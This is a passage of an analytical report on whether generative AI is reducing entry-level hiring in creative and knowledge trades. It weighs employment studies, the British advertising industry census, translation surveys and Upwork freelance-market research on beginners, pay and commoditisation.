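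Junior employment at AI adopters and at other firms moved in parallel until the end of 2022. Within six quarters, it had fallen about 9% at adopters relative to other firms, while the trend in senior employment did not change. Hosseini and Lichtinger found a similar result when they compared juniors with seniors at the same firm, which rules out a general downturn at adopters as the cause. Slower hiring again explains most of the fall. They also found no evidence that junior employment at adopters reacts more strongly to unexpected interest-rate changes.

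In their analysis of job advertisements, adopters' descriptions of junior jobs increasingly left out tasks that AI can do after 2023, but did not measurably add tasks typical of senior jobs. Promotions became only slightly more common. This is some evidence against the hope that juniors freed from routine work will start on harder work sooner.

The fall began only months after ChatGPT's release, which is fast for automation. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers may have stopped hiring for work they expected AI to do later. If they expected too much of AI, some of the jobs could come back.

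### The Danish records

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found no such effect in Denmark. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces about their chatbot use and linked the answers to official records of jobs and earnings. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including journalists and marketing professionals.

Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen in Denmark too. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encourage chatbot use than at those that do not, even when the employer also paid for training and its own chatbot. Humlum and Vestergaard rule out average effects larger than 2% on chatbot users' earnings or hours.

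They did find that chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, especially into IT support and to some extent office work. AI may have helped these people get jobs in which they had little experience, or people who had just started a new job may have found chatbots more useful.

| Study | What it compares | Who counts as junior | Data end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Jobs more and less exposed to AI | Ages 22–25 | June 2026 | 19% shortfall |
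| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Firms that have and have not advertised for AI specialists | People in junior positions | Early 2025 | About 9% fewer juniors |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workplaces that do and do not encourage chatbots | Early-career workers | December 2024 | No difference |

### Why the studies disagree

A firm that recruits someone to install AI is probably committed to changing how it works. An employer can encourage chatbot use with just an email, and about 43% of the Danish employers encouraged it. Even where the employer did nothing, about 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work. The Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that didn't may therefore have been too alike to show a difference, although workplaces that invested more also showed no effect, which counts against this explanation.

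The American firms that adopted AI may also differ from other firms in other ways. They are larger, and a firm that is already reorganising may both hire an AI specialist and cut its graduate intake. The two groups followed parallel trends before 2023, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule out a reorganisation that began that year.

Employers' expectations could explain why the results differ. If Danish employers held back on hiring juniors because they expected AI to improve, hiring would fall both where people used chatbots and where they did not. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that this would push their estimates towards zero. But the same pattern would appear if AI had nothing to do with the fall, and we can't tell from the Danish data which explanation is right.

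The dates also matter, because the Danish records end 18 months before the American payroll data. In the payroll data, the decline that remains after firm-level controls becomes significant only in 2024. But Hosseini and Lichtinger, who also study American firms and control for each firm's overall path, find the decline about a year earlier, from early 2023.

AI probably accounts for some of the American decline since 2024, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they do not regard any single study, including their own, as definitive.

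### What would show cause

A convincing test needs firms that get AI for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. For example, an advertising group with forty agencies could choose twenty by lottery to receive a new AI system a year early, then count the beginners each agency hires. Researchers have offered Microsoft's Copilot assistant to randomly chosen workers, but experiments on individuals provide little evidence about how many people their employers will recruit.

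Even a lottery to decide which agencies get the AI system first would miss some effects. The twenty agencies still waiting might stop hiring because they know the system is coming, or might lose clients to the agencies that already have it. To capture these effects, researchers would also need records covering every employer in a country, with each worker's age and occupation.

An easier but weaker test is to compare when junior hiring fell in different trades. If AI is the cause, junior hiring in each trade should fall around the time that AI tools become able to do its entry-level work, which happens at different times in, say, copywriting and rotoscoping. If the cause were interest rates or remote work, there would be no reason to expect the declines to follow that order.

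### Designers, writers and editors

None of these studies separately estimates junior hiring for designers, writers or film editors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues chart individual occupations that include software developers, customer service agents and health aides. The nearest to creative work is a combined group of marketing and sales managers. Writers and editors do not appear in the paper's lists of the fifty largest occupations in each fifth. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the main results every month and charts developers, customer service, stock clerks and home health aides.

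There is some indirect evidence that employers are hiring fewer juniors because of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other measures of exposure to AI, including one based on image generation, and found that young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10 to 13%, depending on the measure. Hosseini and Lichtinger quote a recruiter whose marketing agency clients have "all but stopped requesting entry-level staff". In Denmark, however, chatbot use had no significant effect on the earnings of journalists or marketing professionals.

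Payroll data also cover creative trades poorly. The ADP sample includes very few firms with fewer than ten employees, so it misses most small studios, and it includes no freelancers. Studies of freelance platforms cover some freelancers, and a census of British advertising agencies shows a fall in young staff.

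## First jobs in advertising, design, animation and other creative trades

British advertising has some of the best data on young workers in a creative trade. Each September the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising (IPA), the trade body for agencies, surveys its members on the number and ages of their employees. In the 2025 census, the IPA (2026) counted 2,936 employees aged 25 and under, 19.2% fewer than a year earlier. The number of older employees fell by 4.9%. Employees aged 25 and under had made up about 14% of the workforce in 2024 but accounted for 38% of the fall in headcount.

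Agencies that make advertisements did much worse than media agencies, which plan campaigns and buy the space for them.

| IPA census, September 2025 | Creative and other non-media agencies | Media agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 12,659 | 12,304 |
| Change in employees since 2024 | −14.3% | +2.4% |
| Change in vacancies since 2024 | −47.2% | −34.7% |
| Staff turnover over the year | 27.6% | 21.7% |
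| Agencies that expect to cut staff because of AI | 30% | 10% |

The number of young staff can fall this fast even if agencies dismiss none of them. If the 3,632 young employees of 2024 were spread evenly over the ages 21 to 25, about 730 of them turned 26 during the year. The group would therefore shrink by a fifth if agencies recruited only enough young people to replace those who left. Two other figures also point to slow hiring: open vacancies fell from 1,149 to 680, and redundancies made up only 14.3% of the departures for which agencies gave details. In the American payroll records, too, employers recruited fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them.

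The share of responding agencies that employed graduate trainees or apprentices also fell, from 56% in 2024 to 43.4% in 2025. These figures count agencies rather than trainees, so an agency that cut its intake from ten people to one would still be included.

Larger British employers also pay an Apprenticeship Levy, which they can recover only by spending it on apprentices' training. IPA members left more than 85% of theirs unused. In LBB's *UK Job Markets Cool Down 58percent As Entry Level Creatives Lose Hope*, the IPA adviser Gwyn March says that many agencies use the money to train existing staff or treat it as a tax. So agencies have money for courses, but the levy doesn't pay for an apprentice's wages or a senior colleague's time, which routine work used to cover.

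### How much of the fall comes from AI

Only 8% of agencies told the IPA that they had cut staff in the past year as a direct result of AI, though 24% expected to do so in the next year. Research Live's *UK advertising industry headcount declines, finds IPA census* reports that the census covered 201 agencies. If they all answered the question, about 16 had made such cuts, but the 8% figure doesn't show how large those agencies were or how many jobs they cut.

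The question may also miss junior posts that agencies left unfilled. An agency that doesn't fill a junior post because software now resizes the banners hasn't cut anyone, so it might well answer no. The IPA reports that in the 2026 Business Barometer, a survey of employers in general, 42% named AI as a factor in recruiting fewer beginners. The two figures come from different groups of employers, but the wording of the question probably explains some of the gap between 8% and 42%.

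Other agencies may be too quick to blame AI. The Media Leader's *Agency employment declines 6.8% as creative roles hollowed out* raises the possibility of "AI-washing", and notes that share prices at the big agency groups WPP, Omnicom and Publicis had been falling for months. Investors would probably be less worried by staff cuts attributed to AI than by cuts attributed to a loss of clients.

The media journalist Omar Oakes, in *An 'exodus' in advertising?*, thinks the trouble is economic. Headcount at IPA agencies grew by 19% in 2022, after the lockdowns, and by 2025 it was roughly back to its pre-pandemic level. This hiring spree could also explain much of the fall in the share of staff aged 25 and under, from 17.4% to 11.8% in three years, because somebody hired at 23 during the spree was 26 by 2025.

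The number of young staff began to fall before the job losses. In the IPA's previous census, total headcount rose by 157 while the number of young employees fell. This could have happened because the recruits of 2022 were getting older or because agencies had come to prefer experienced people. To tell which, we would need the number of juniors hired each year, not the number employed.

Mergers and lost clients explain some of the job losses, but they fit the evidence less well than Oakes suggests. WPP cut 7,000 jobs worldwide between June 2024 and June 2025, mostly within the census year. Omnicom announced another 4,000 cuts in December 2025, after buying its rival Interpublic, but that was three months after the census date. Both companies had made earlier cuts, and Oakes can't say how many of them were in Britain. He also mentions that WPP lost several international media accounts, but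 media agencies were the ones that grew in Britain.

Some of the work has moved elsewhere. According to Oakes, brands are bringing advertising in-house and small independent agencies are growing. The census covers only agencies that were IPA members on census day, so it can miss jobs in in-house teams and small independent agencies.

First jobs were becoming scarce across Britain at the same time. In July 2025, they made up about a fifth of vacancies on the job site Adzuna, down from an average of 27% between 2022 and 2024. Bloomberg's *Young Britons Face Worst Jobs Market Since Covid After Tax Hike* (2025) attributes the fall to higher employment costs as well as AI. Marcomm News' *The Creative Industry is losing its Juniors* cites a finding by Lancaster University's Work Foundation that starter vacancies for associate professional roles, which include advertising and marketing, have fallen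 73% since 2016. That period starts six years before ChatGPT, so the figure may include a long decline unrelated to generative AI.

Higher employment costs affect both kinds of agency, so they can't easily explain why creative agencies shrank while media agencies grew. AI might explain it, because it can now write copy and make pictures, and creative agencies are three times as likely as media agencies to expect AI cuts. Oakes would disagree, since he thinks media agencies' work is easier to automate. But he accepts that AI is doing some junior tasks and that the reports of fewer entry-level roles are more or less true. AI probably accounts for part of the fall in junior jobs at creative agencies, but the census can't show how much.

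### American and Australian agencies

People aged 20 to 24 held 10.5% of US jobs in advertising, public relations and related services in 2019 and 6.5% in 2024, according to EMARKETER's *Advertising industry internships continue to fall amid AI and uncertainty*. The 2024 share was the lowest since 2020, so it had presumably recovered after the pandemic and then dropped again. Staff-level advertising jobs have fallen 11% since 2022, while the number of managers and executives has hardly changed.

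The summer rise in internships has also shrunk. In 2022, there were 125% more interns in June than in January, but more recently there were only 40% more. EMARKETER names the economy, mergers and AI as causes but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

The Australian figures look worse. In May 2026, IAB Australia, a trade body for digital advertising, reviewed 54 organisations and found that only 1% of vacancies were entry-level, while half were for people with at least six years' experience. *Agencies react to 1% entry-level hiring* (McCleery, 2026) reports a record low vacancy rate of 2.4%. At those rates, a sector with 10,000 jobs would have 240 vacancies, two or three of them for beginners.

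The agency group Publicis objected that it had tripled its hiring of coordinators, a junior role, over the past year. Without a starting number, this could mean 15 people or 300. Agencies may also fill junior places through graduate schemes and internships without advertising them, in which case the 1% figure is too low. McCleery writes that agencies have automated or offshored most of the old entry-level tasks, such as reporting and building presentations. Offshoring these tasks removes the same first jobs as automating them.

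At least one American agency, PMG, is still hiring many beginners. Digiday's *‘There’s no room for purists’* reports that PMG filled 190 roles in 2025, 80 of them with people early in their careers. But the agency concentrated on hiring for software development, engineering and AI automation. These are first jobs at an advertising company, but they probably don't turn people into copywriters or art directors.

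### The D&AD report on lost practice

D&AD's *AI & Creativity Report 2026* makes the fullest case that juniors are losing the work they learned from. It argues that layouts, first drafts, mock-ups and research gave juniors the instincts they needed later. Creative Boom's *D&AD has a stark message for creatives* quotes its line "The repetition was the curriculum." A professor D&AD interviewed expects that nobody will replace today's juniors and mid-level creatives when they move up. D&AD predicts that agencies will lack senior creatives in 2031 because of the juniors they did not hire in 2025.

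D&AD's evidence comes from 197 interviews in 30 countries. It lists founders, creative directors, strategists, producers and lecturers among the interviewees, but not juniors. The interviews lasted 82 hours in total, or about 25 minutes each. They are good evidence of what employers and teachers fear, but the interviewees can only guess how much a beginner learns from a first draft that AI wrote.

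D&AD takes its figures on young staff from the IPA census and American labour statistics, so they aren't independent confirmation either. D&AD does name other causes, including mergers, cost-cutting and weak share prices.

Shutterstock Studios, which sponsored the report, is part of Shutterstock, a company that sells stock pictures and AI image tools. The report's conclusion that AI works best when skilled people use it suits a company in that business.

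D&AD also analysed more than 10,000 entries to its awards, and The Stable's *What separates great creative work from average* reports the main results. In 2026, entrants declared AI use in 27.6% of entries, more than twice the previous year's share. Of the entries that declared AI, 56.2% used generative AI, compared with 44.7% of those that won a Pencil, D&AD's award.

This may mean that generated work is weaker, that juries dislike it, or that entrants use it most in categories where few people win. In any case, the award data concern the finished work and don't show whether someone in a first job learned anything by making it.

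D&AD reports that seven in ten agencies have kept their old pricing while AI has sped up their work, and that clients have benefited. This makes sense if agencies bill by the hour, because the rate is the same but the job takes fewer hours. Clients then pay for less of the time in which juniors used to learn, so agencies have to find the money for that training elsewhere.

### Design studios

The evidence for graphic design comes mostly from interviews. Retouching, cropping, making banners and writing variants of copy were standard junior tasks, and AI now does them from a single prompt, according to It's Nice That's *Welcome to the entry-level void* (2025). Kelin Carolyn Zhang, who taught an AI course at Rhode Island School of Design, says her students send out portfolios and hear nothing back. Dev Makker had made over 500 cold connections on LinkedIn by the time he graduated from Parsons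 School of Design in 2025. He has an internship and thinks only a few percent of his year do.

The article also cites remote work and tight budgets as causes, and it compares AI with desktop publishing, which eliminated the paste-up artist's job very quickly in the 1980s. But studios then needed people who understood both the old craft and the new tools.

Creative Bloq's *Are junior creative roles really disappearing?* (2026) reports an analysis of 100 job listings, of which 13% were entry-level. We can't tell from one count whether the share has fallen. Tyler Berry, co-founder of the design agency YeahNice, says the economy is more to blame than AI.

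Rosa Rolo of Major Players, a creative recruitment agency, told Fan for *What impact is AI having on entry-level and junior creative jobs?* (2024) that entry-level roles had dwindled in 2023, but that she had seen no evidence that AI was the main reason. Only 17% of businesses in her firm's research felt confident enough about AI to invest in it. Her assessment was probably fair for 2023, but it is weak evidence about later years, since 88.3% of agencies in the 2025 IPA census described AI's impact on how they work as considerable.

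The digital agency Dept has slowed its junior hiring. Jeff Bowerman, its executive creative director, attributes this to the pace of work, the time and energy that training takes, and the difficulty of training people when staff are often at home. Dept still has 25 paid interns, from a scheme that attracts around 350 applicants, and it usually creates internships only when it can later offer junior jobs. A designer in Design Bridge's *Changing reality of entry level roles* likewise says that clients want everything faster and cheaper, which leaves less time for training.

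These explanations are hard to separate from AI. If clients expect work sooner because they know AI exists, a studio may lose the time to train juniors even though no software does their tasks. Its managers could truthfully say that AI hadn't replaced anyone.

Several employers say that junior roles have changed rather than disappeared. Emily Rickard, head of the design and animation company Buck, now prefers generalists to specialists in one craft. Luke Povee of the Australian agency Yango says junior work is moving from carrying out tasks to analysis and strategy. This shift would be good for beginners if the new work taught them as much as the old. But American job advertisements don't yet support the employers' account. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms adopting AI dropped routine tasks from junior jobs without measurably adding senior tasks.

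Surveys give mixed support to another common claim among employers, that juniors have an advantage because they grew up with the technology. In early 2024, Major Players found that 46% of people aged 18 to 24 used AI at least a few times a week, compared with 36% of older people. But in the 2025 census of advertising staff, juniors were the least likely to use generative AI regularly. In Adobe's *How creatives are thinking about AI*, 18- to 24-year-olds were also the least excited about it.

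### Film, games, illustration and journalism

Figures that separate juniors from seniors are much harder to find in other creative trades, and several of these trades have lost work for reasons unrelated to AI. In film and television, streaming services cut back on new series after expanding rapidly, and the Hollywood strikes of 2023 stopped production for months. A visual effects studio with no film to work on doesn't need a junior roto artist, whether or not AI can do rotoscoping. Japanese animation, by contrast, had too much rushed work, and its training had deteriorated long before generative AI.

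To isolate AI's effect in film and animation, researchers would have to compare junior and senior staff at studios with a steady supply of work. Opinion surveys can't do this. In Adobe's survey, video professionals were the group most likely to see AI as a professional threat, but only 25.8% of them did, and Adobe sells them AI tools.

Games companies hired heavily during the pandemic and have laid off thousands of people since. When a studio closes, its experienced artists apply for other jobs, sometimes ones that might have gone to beginners. The junior share of new hires can therefore fall sharply when the industry shrinks, even if AI plays no part. Better evidence of AI's effect would be a studio that is growing and uses AI for simple artwork, but hires fewer junior artists than before.

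Illustrators mostly work freelance, and their first job is often a cheap commission, such as a picture for a blog post. If a client generates the picture with AI instead, employment records would show no change, because nobody has been dismissed.

Local newspapers were once a common place to start in journalism, but many closed or cut staff as advertising moved online. DIGIT Lab's *Four in five designers 81 percent say AI dulls creativity* (2026) found that 63% of British writers and journalists said AI dulls creativity, compared with 81% of designers. Across all the trades surveyed, 94% of people used AI in their work, and 70% worried that it would limit opportunities or replace roles. These answers don't show whether editors are hiring fewer trainees.

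### Translation, ten years on

Translators have worked with capable AI for longer than anyone else in these trades. Neural machine translation, which learns from large numbers of existing translations, arrived in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025) received 1,322 responses, mostly from freelancers, small companies, students and university staff. Companies and freelancers both reported using machine translation in more than half of their professional work.

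Much of a translator's job is now post-editing, or correcting a machine's draft. Some agencies now propose similar work for juniors, who would judge and improve AI's output instead of making the first version. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) reports that in a 2022 French survey of translators, 57% refused post-editing because they found it dull or badly paid. It also cites British research in which people who did more post-editing felt less fairly paid and less suited to their jobs. Post-editing may not be the cause, because translators with poor clients may get more of this work.

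Internships are the best available measure of whether companies still take beginners. In Slator's *European Translation Survey 2022*, 20% of respondents offered no internships. The share of companies that took no interns was 25% in 2024 and 35% (62 of 179) in 2025.

The last jump may be partly due to a change in which companies answered the survey. Those in the 2025 survey were much smaller on average than those in the previous one, and the main reason companies give for refusing interns is that they are too small or lack the resources. Some companies have closed their offices and say an internship is nearly impossible when everyone works from home. Others have no suitable work for an intern.

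AI may well be the reason for that last answer. Bowker and Rodrigues explain that trainees used to learn on general or straightforward texts, which AI now increasingly translates. They also ask whether employers will invest in a promising trainee who can't yet outperform AI, which is how a translation company would encounter the automation threshold.

Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed members of Quebec's professional association for translators in late 2025. Of the 48 translators in a position to supervise students, 23 said AI had made them less willing or no longer willing to do so, and 7 said it had made them more willing. These numbers are small, and only 175 of the association's roughly 2,750 members completed the survey.

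Even a modest loss of supervisors could matter in Quebec, however, because the degrees that qualify a person for the title of certified translator must include a work placement. A student without one may not be able to finish the degree, whereas a beginner at an advertising agency who has not done an internship can still show a portfolio.

There are also fewer jobs for qualified translators. In the 2025 European survey, 39% of companies said they had cut staff and 11% said they had added staff. Of all the companies, 77% attributed the decline in business to structural change in the industry, mainly the rapid adoption of language technology, and only 14% expected business to return to normal. The companies are giving their own opinions, but they have watched clients switch to machines for years. The Canadian government's Translation Bureau, the country's main employer of translators, plans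 to cut its workforce by a quarter by 2030.

In 2024, the least experienced freelancers were confident that freelancing was a sustainable career, but a year later they had lost that confidence completely. The average European bachelor's programme in translation or interpreting started with 102 students in 2025, down from 117. Students who had done an internship expected far less growth and fewer jobs than those who had not.

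People can therefore give up on entering these trades before any employer turns them down. This also makes the hiring figures harder to interpret, because a company may hire fewer beginners when fewer people want to enter the field. For now, there seem to be fewer places than applicants, since students name finding a suitable internship as a major challenge.

*Work Prospects for Linguists* (Hebblethwaite, 2026) reports on a poll in early 2026 that asked members of Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL) about their prospects for the year. The most common answer was pessimism, at 42%, but nearly a third were optimistic. Some had clients who seemed to be coming back after trying AI, and interpreters were doing better than translators. However, one member complained that there are too few entry-level jobs and internships, and that agencies want experienced translators without training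 any. A recovery that comes from clients returning to translators they already know would do little for graduates who have no clients yet.

Small European language companies declined in 2024, while the larger international ones had flat growth, and those that specialise in interpreting and audiovisual work were reportedly thriving. Subtitling was the most popular specialisation among students in the European survey. Some beginners may find first jobs in these fields, at least until AI is as good at subtitles and speech as it is at ordinary documents.

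Most experienced translators can't raise their prices, which they should be able to do if machine translation had already caused a shortage of experts. Prices in the European survey started to fall in 2023 and fell further in 2024, and one CIOL member expected to leave the industry in 2026 after 28 years. Demand for translators seems to have fallen at least as fast as the supply of good ones.

That could change if many experienced people leave. In a Quebec survey, 29.4% of translators said AI had made them think about leaving. Almost half of those who reported their experience had worked for more than 20 years, so many will retire before long anyway. Only 4 out of 186 had been translating for two years or less. The real share of newcomers is probably higher, because surveys of professional associations tend to miss beginners. Even so, a trade with so few newcomers would struggle to replace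 even half of the people near the end of their careers.

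## What freelance markets show about beginners and about the reward for skill

Many illustrators, copywriters and translators start by doing small jobs for strangers. Payroll records don't include this work, but online marketplaces such as Upwork record it in detail. A client posts a task, such as designing a logo or writing a blog article, and freelancers offer to do it. The client chooses a freelancer after looking at their hourly rates, reviews and past jobs.

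Freelance markets react quickly to new technology. A client who would rather use ChatGPT doesn't post the next job. Employers decide more slowly, because an employee also answers emails, attends meetings and deals with clients, and early AI tools could do only some of that. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* gives this as the reason to look for early effects among freelancers.

For the same reason, the results may not carry over to a studio or an agency, where a senior colleague corrects a junior's work. A beginner on Upwork also charges little to get started, but gets practice and reviews in return and not much teaching, because the client just wants the logo. The platform data also leave out outside work, so a designer who leaves for a regular client looks the same as one who has run out of jobs.

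### Fewer small jobs

*Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) compared job posts for writing and coding with posts for data entry, audio and video work, which early language models affected less. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to the others. After image generators appeared in 2022, posts for image creation fell by 17%. Their 2024 working paper used almost 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023 and found falls of 30% for writing, 18% for graphic design and 16% for 3D modelling.

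The writing and coding jobs that remained were more complex and better paid. But average pay rises whenever low-paid jobs disappear, so this doesn't show that skilled people earn more. Suppose a platform has six simple jobs at 30 dollars and four complex ones at 200, an average of 98 dollars. If AI takes three of the simple jobs, which a beginner could have done, the average rises to 127 dollars even though no client pays more for any job.

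In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 3 million job posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 kinds of skill. They called a skill substitutable if a person without expertise could use a language model to do the work about as well as an expert. They called it complementary if the work still needed an expert but a language model could at least halve the expert's time. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, applied these definitions, and the researchers checked its answers by hand.

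Posts for substitutable work, mainly writing and translation, fell by 24% relative to work that language models hardly affect. Posts for "about us" pages fell by 59%, property descriptions by 52%, translation between Western European languages by 23% and blog articles by 20%. Posts for fiction writing, editing and explainer video scripts did not fall significantly. Jobs of up to three weeks fell by 25% and accounted for most of the loss. Jobs of 18 weeks or more fell by 6%, which is not statistically significant.

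Clients on this platform can also say what experience they want, and the novice option reads "I am willing to hire an inexperienced freelancer cheaply". Teutloff and colleagues found that in work that AI complements, posts for novices fell by 15% relative to novice posts in unaffected work, while posts for more experienced people hardly changed. They suggest that companies' own junior staff became productive enough with AI to replace novice freelancers.

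Their estimates also give the change in each group before any comparison with unaffected work, and these changes look different.

| Experience wanted | Unaffected work | Complementary work | Substitutable work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +34% | +14% | +11% |
| Intermediate | +14% | +11% | −14% |
| Veteran | +19% | +14% | −12% |

Novice posts in complementary work grew as fast as veteran posts. This growth counts as a decline only when compared with novice posts in unaffected work, which grew by a third for reasons nobody has explained. So the finding that AI reduces complementary work for novices depends on assuming that, without AI, novice posts in complementary work would also have grown by a third.

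In work that AI can substitute for, only job posts asking for novices grew. But the differences between experience levels are not statistically significant, and only about a tenth of posts ask for novices. Clients who choose the novice option are also asking for a low price, so the growth could mean that clients who once wanted an experienced writer now want a cheap one.

Competition for the remaining substitutable work increased. Applicants per post rose by about 22% relative to unaffected work, mostly because there were fewer posts. A newcomer without reviews could once stand out by writing a careful application for each job. Galdin and Silbert (2025) found that such applications now help less, because anyone can produce one with a language model.

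### Did the best freelancers lose the most?

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers. After ChatGPT's release, writers, proofreaders and copy editors started 2% fewer jobs a month than freelancers in less affected occupations, and earned 5.2% less. Designers, image editors and artists had almost identical losses after the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. The 2% loss looks small because most freelancers start no new job in a typical month. The chance that a writer or editor started any job in a month fell by 1.2 percentage points, which Hui and colleagues estimate is a relative drop of about a tenth.

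*Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, said that top freelancers were suffering most. Hui and colleagues themselves call the evidence only "suggestive", and their results depend on how they measure quality.

| Measure of a freelancer's quality | Writers and editors | Designers and artists |
|---|---|---|
| "Top Rated" badge | Larger losses | No significant difference |
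| Hourly rate | Larger losses | No significant difference |
| Success rate on past jobs | Larger losses | Larger losses |
| Past earnings | Larger losses, weaker for income | Larger losses |
| Skill level of past jobs | Larger losses of jobs only | Larger losses |
| Number of past jobs | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The "Top Rated" badge isn't very exclusive, since 34% of the freelancers had it. Hui and colleagues also recorded badges, hourly rates and success rates only in April 2023, after the AI tools had appeared, so the tools may already have affected some of these measures.

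The effect of past earnings is much smaller than Hui and colleagues state. They write that for writers and editors, 1% higher past earnings went with an extra 0.5% loss of jobs. But their calculation uses a nearly logarithmic scale, on which the coefficient means an extra 0.005%. A writer who had earned twice as much as another would lose about 0.35% more jobs and 1.2% more income.

Busy freelancers would also appear to lose more even if AI reduced everyone's work by the same proportion. If everyone lost a tenth of their work, a writer who had worked in 50% of months would now work in 45%, a fall of five points, while one who had worked in 10% of months would now work in 9%, a fall of one point. Hui and colleagues' method includes the months without work, so it would show a larger loss for the busier writer.

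Some freelancers may have chosen to do less work on the platform. According to Knowledge at Wharton, those who were active before ChatGPT sent 51 to 62% fewer applications after its release, and those in threatened fields such as copywriting were more likely to move into other kinds of work. The best freelancers probably have the most alternatives. Hui and colleagues provide fairly good evidence that a good record did not protect freelancers, but they don't establish that the best ones lost the largest share of their work.

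### Skill, price and who wins the contract

If clients believe that anyone with AI can write acceptable copy, they have less reason to pay for a better copywriter. Commoditisation means that buyers treat workers of different skill as interchangeable and choose more by price. *The Commoditization of Labor* (Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2026) models how this can happen inside firms. When tasks are standardised, output depends less on who does the work, so a firm can fill vacancies more easily and has less need to pay well. Productivity rises, but wages can fall. In one calculation, more standardisation at the largest firms raises their output per worker by over 25% and cuts their pay premium over small firms from 50% to 30% (summarised in Kim, 2026, *Discussion of "The Commoditization of Labor"*).

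Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, looked for the same change among freelancers. They followed 49,610 Upwork workers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Their data end almost three years later than Hui and colleagues'.

Siddiq and Zhang divided what a client sees about a worker into four parts. Three concern skill: the worker's self-description, their education and past employment, and their reviews and badges on the platform. The fourth is the posted hourly rate. They used a language model to turn the text into numbers, then fitted a separate model for each quarter to predict how many contracts a worker gets, measured as the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts.

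They then calculated how much each part contributes to a worker's prediction. In a simplified example, the average worker scores 0.6. The model predicts 0.9 for a copywriter from her reviews alone, 0.7 from her price alone, and 1.1 from both. Her reviews add 0.3 if they are used first and 0.4 if they are added after her price, so their contribution is the average, 0.35. Calculated the same way, her price contributes 0.15. The two contributions add up to 0.5, the difference between her score and the average worker's. With four parts, the calculation needs 16 versions of the model.

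After ChatGPT's release, the combined contribution of the three skill parts fell by about 7.8% in the most exposed job category relative to an unexposed one, and the contribution of price rose by about 1.1%. In the last four quarters, ending in March 2026, the fall was 10.1% and the rise was 1.8%.

These percentages refer to the predicted number of contracts, so they don't mean that clients care 7.8% less about skill. Contracts in the most exposed category fell by 7.0% overall, and the four contributions must add up to roughly that total, as Siddiq and Zhang point out. A worker's profile also reveals their trade. If clients order fewer translations, the word "translator" in a profile predicts fewer contracts, and this appears in the model as a fall in the contribution of skill. That could happen even if clients who still hire translators choose among them as before.

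The rise in the contribution of price is harder to explain this way, since an hourly rate is a much weaker clue to a person's trade. The rise could mean either that clients now prefer cheaper workers or that they treat a high price as a sign of quality, so Siddiq and Zhang ran two further tests.

In one, they compared workers whose profiles had predicted many contracts before ChatGPT with workers whose profiles had predicted few. The gap between the two groups narrowed by 0.064 on the logarithmic scale, or about 6%, in the most exposed category relative to an unexposed one. Equal percentage losses could also produce this result. A freelancer who drops from ten contracts a quarter to nine falls by 0.095 on this scale, while one who had a single contract a year and loses a tenth of that work falls by about 0.017. The gap between them narrows by 0.078 even though both lost the same share of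 their work.

The other test compared expensive workers with cheap ones. The shift towards cheap workers was not significant over the whole period after ChatGPT, but it reached 7.9% in the last four quarters. Expensive workers started with slightly more contracts, so equal losses would narrow this gap as well, though probably by much less. This test is the better evidence of commoditisation and suggests that clients have become more sensitive to price since 2025.

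Even this result is not very secure. Siddiq and Zhang randomly reassigned the exposure scores among 102 job categories 2,000 times. A price shift at least as large as the one in the last four quarters appeared in 12% of these trials, and a narrowing of the skill gap at least as large as the one observed appeared in 17%. Both appeared together in only 0.5%, so the two changes together are stronger evidence than either alone.

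Siddiq and Zhang saw each profile only once, in March 2026, so they had to assume that self-descriptions and prices had not changed much. Prices for hourly contracts support this assumption, because workers who were expensive in 2026 had mostly been expensive before ChatGPT. The sample leaves out people who had closed their accounts. If the best copywriters left because work on Upwork no longer paid enough, the study misses some of the people commoditisation hurt most.

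The sample also includes only people who had a contract in 2022, so it has no newcomers from the ChatGPT era. It can show how the reward for skill has changed, but not whether beginners can still get started.

For creative work, the results mostly cover writing and translation. The exposure score measures only what a language model can do, so it is 0.8 for translation, 0.67 for creative writing and 0.62 for copywriting, but 0.05 for illustration and animation and zero for graphic design. Graphic designers are therefore in the unexposed comparison group, although image generators had already reduced the number of design jobs. If designers have been commoditised too, the study understates the effect.

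### What freelancers in Bangladesh describe

Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, 25 of them students, between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups. Eleven of the 16 expected it to replace somebody else: beginners, people who don't update their skills, people who do basic tasks, or people in another trade.

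One participant, who had moved from graphic design to academic writing, described an unwritten rule among his fellow freelancers against designing a logo for less than five dollars. By 2025, people were charging one to three dollars. He blamed mainly inexperienced freelancers who underbid, and to a lesser extent template tools such as Canva and AI. A beginner who needs 30 dollars a day has to design six logos at five dollars each, or fifteen at two dollars. In an eight-hour day, that drop in price cuts the time for each logo from 80 minutes to 32, which leaves little room for trying anything difficult.

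AI can also lower what freelancers are paid even when clients don't use it. When another participant asked clients why they offered her less, they told her, "I can do this with AI, too." Other clients use AI first and then hire someone to finish the work. A web developer said that clients often build 60 to 70% of a software project with AI and get stuck, and that finishing it takes a fairly senior developer. He also said that one senior graphic designer can now do the work of four people.

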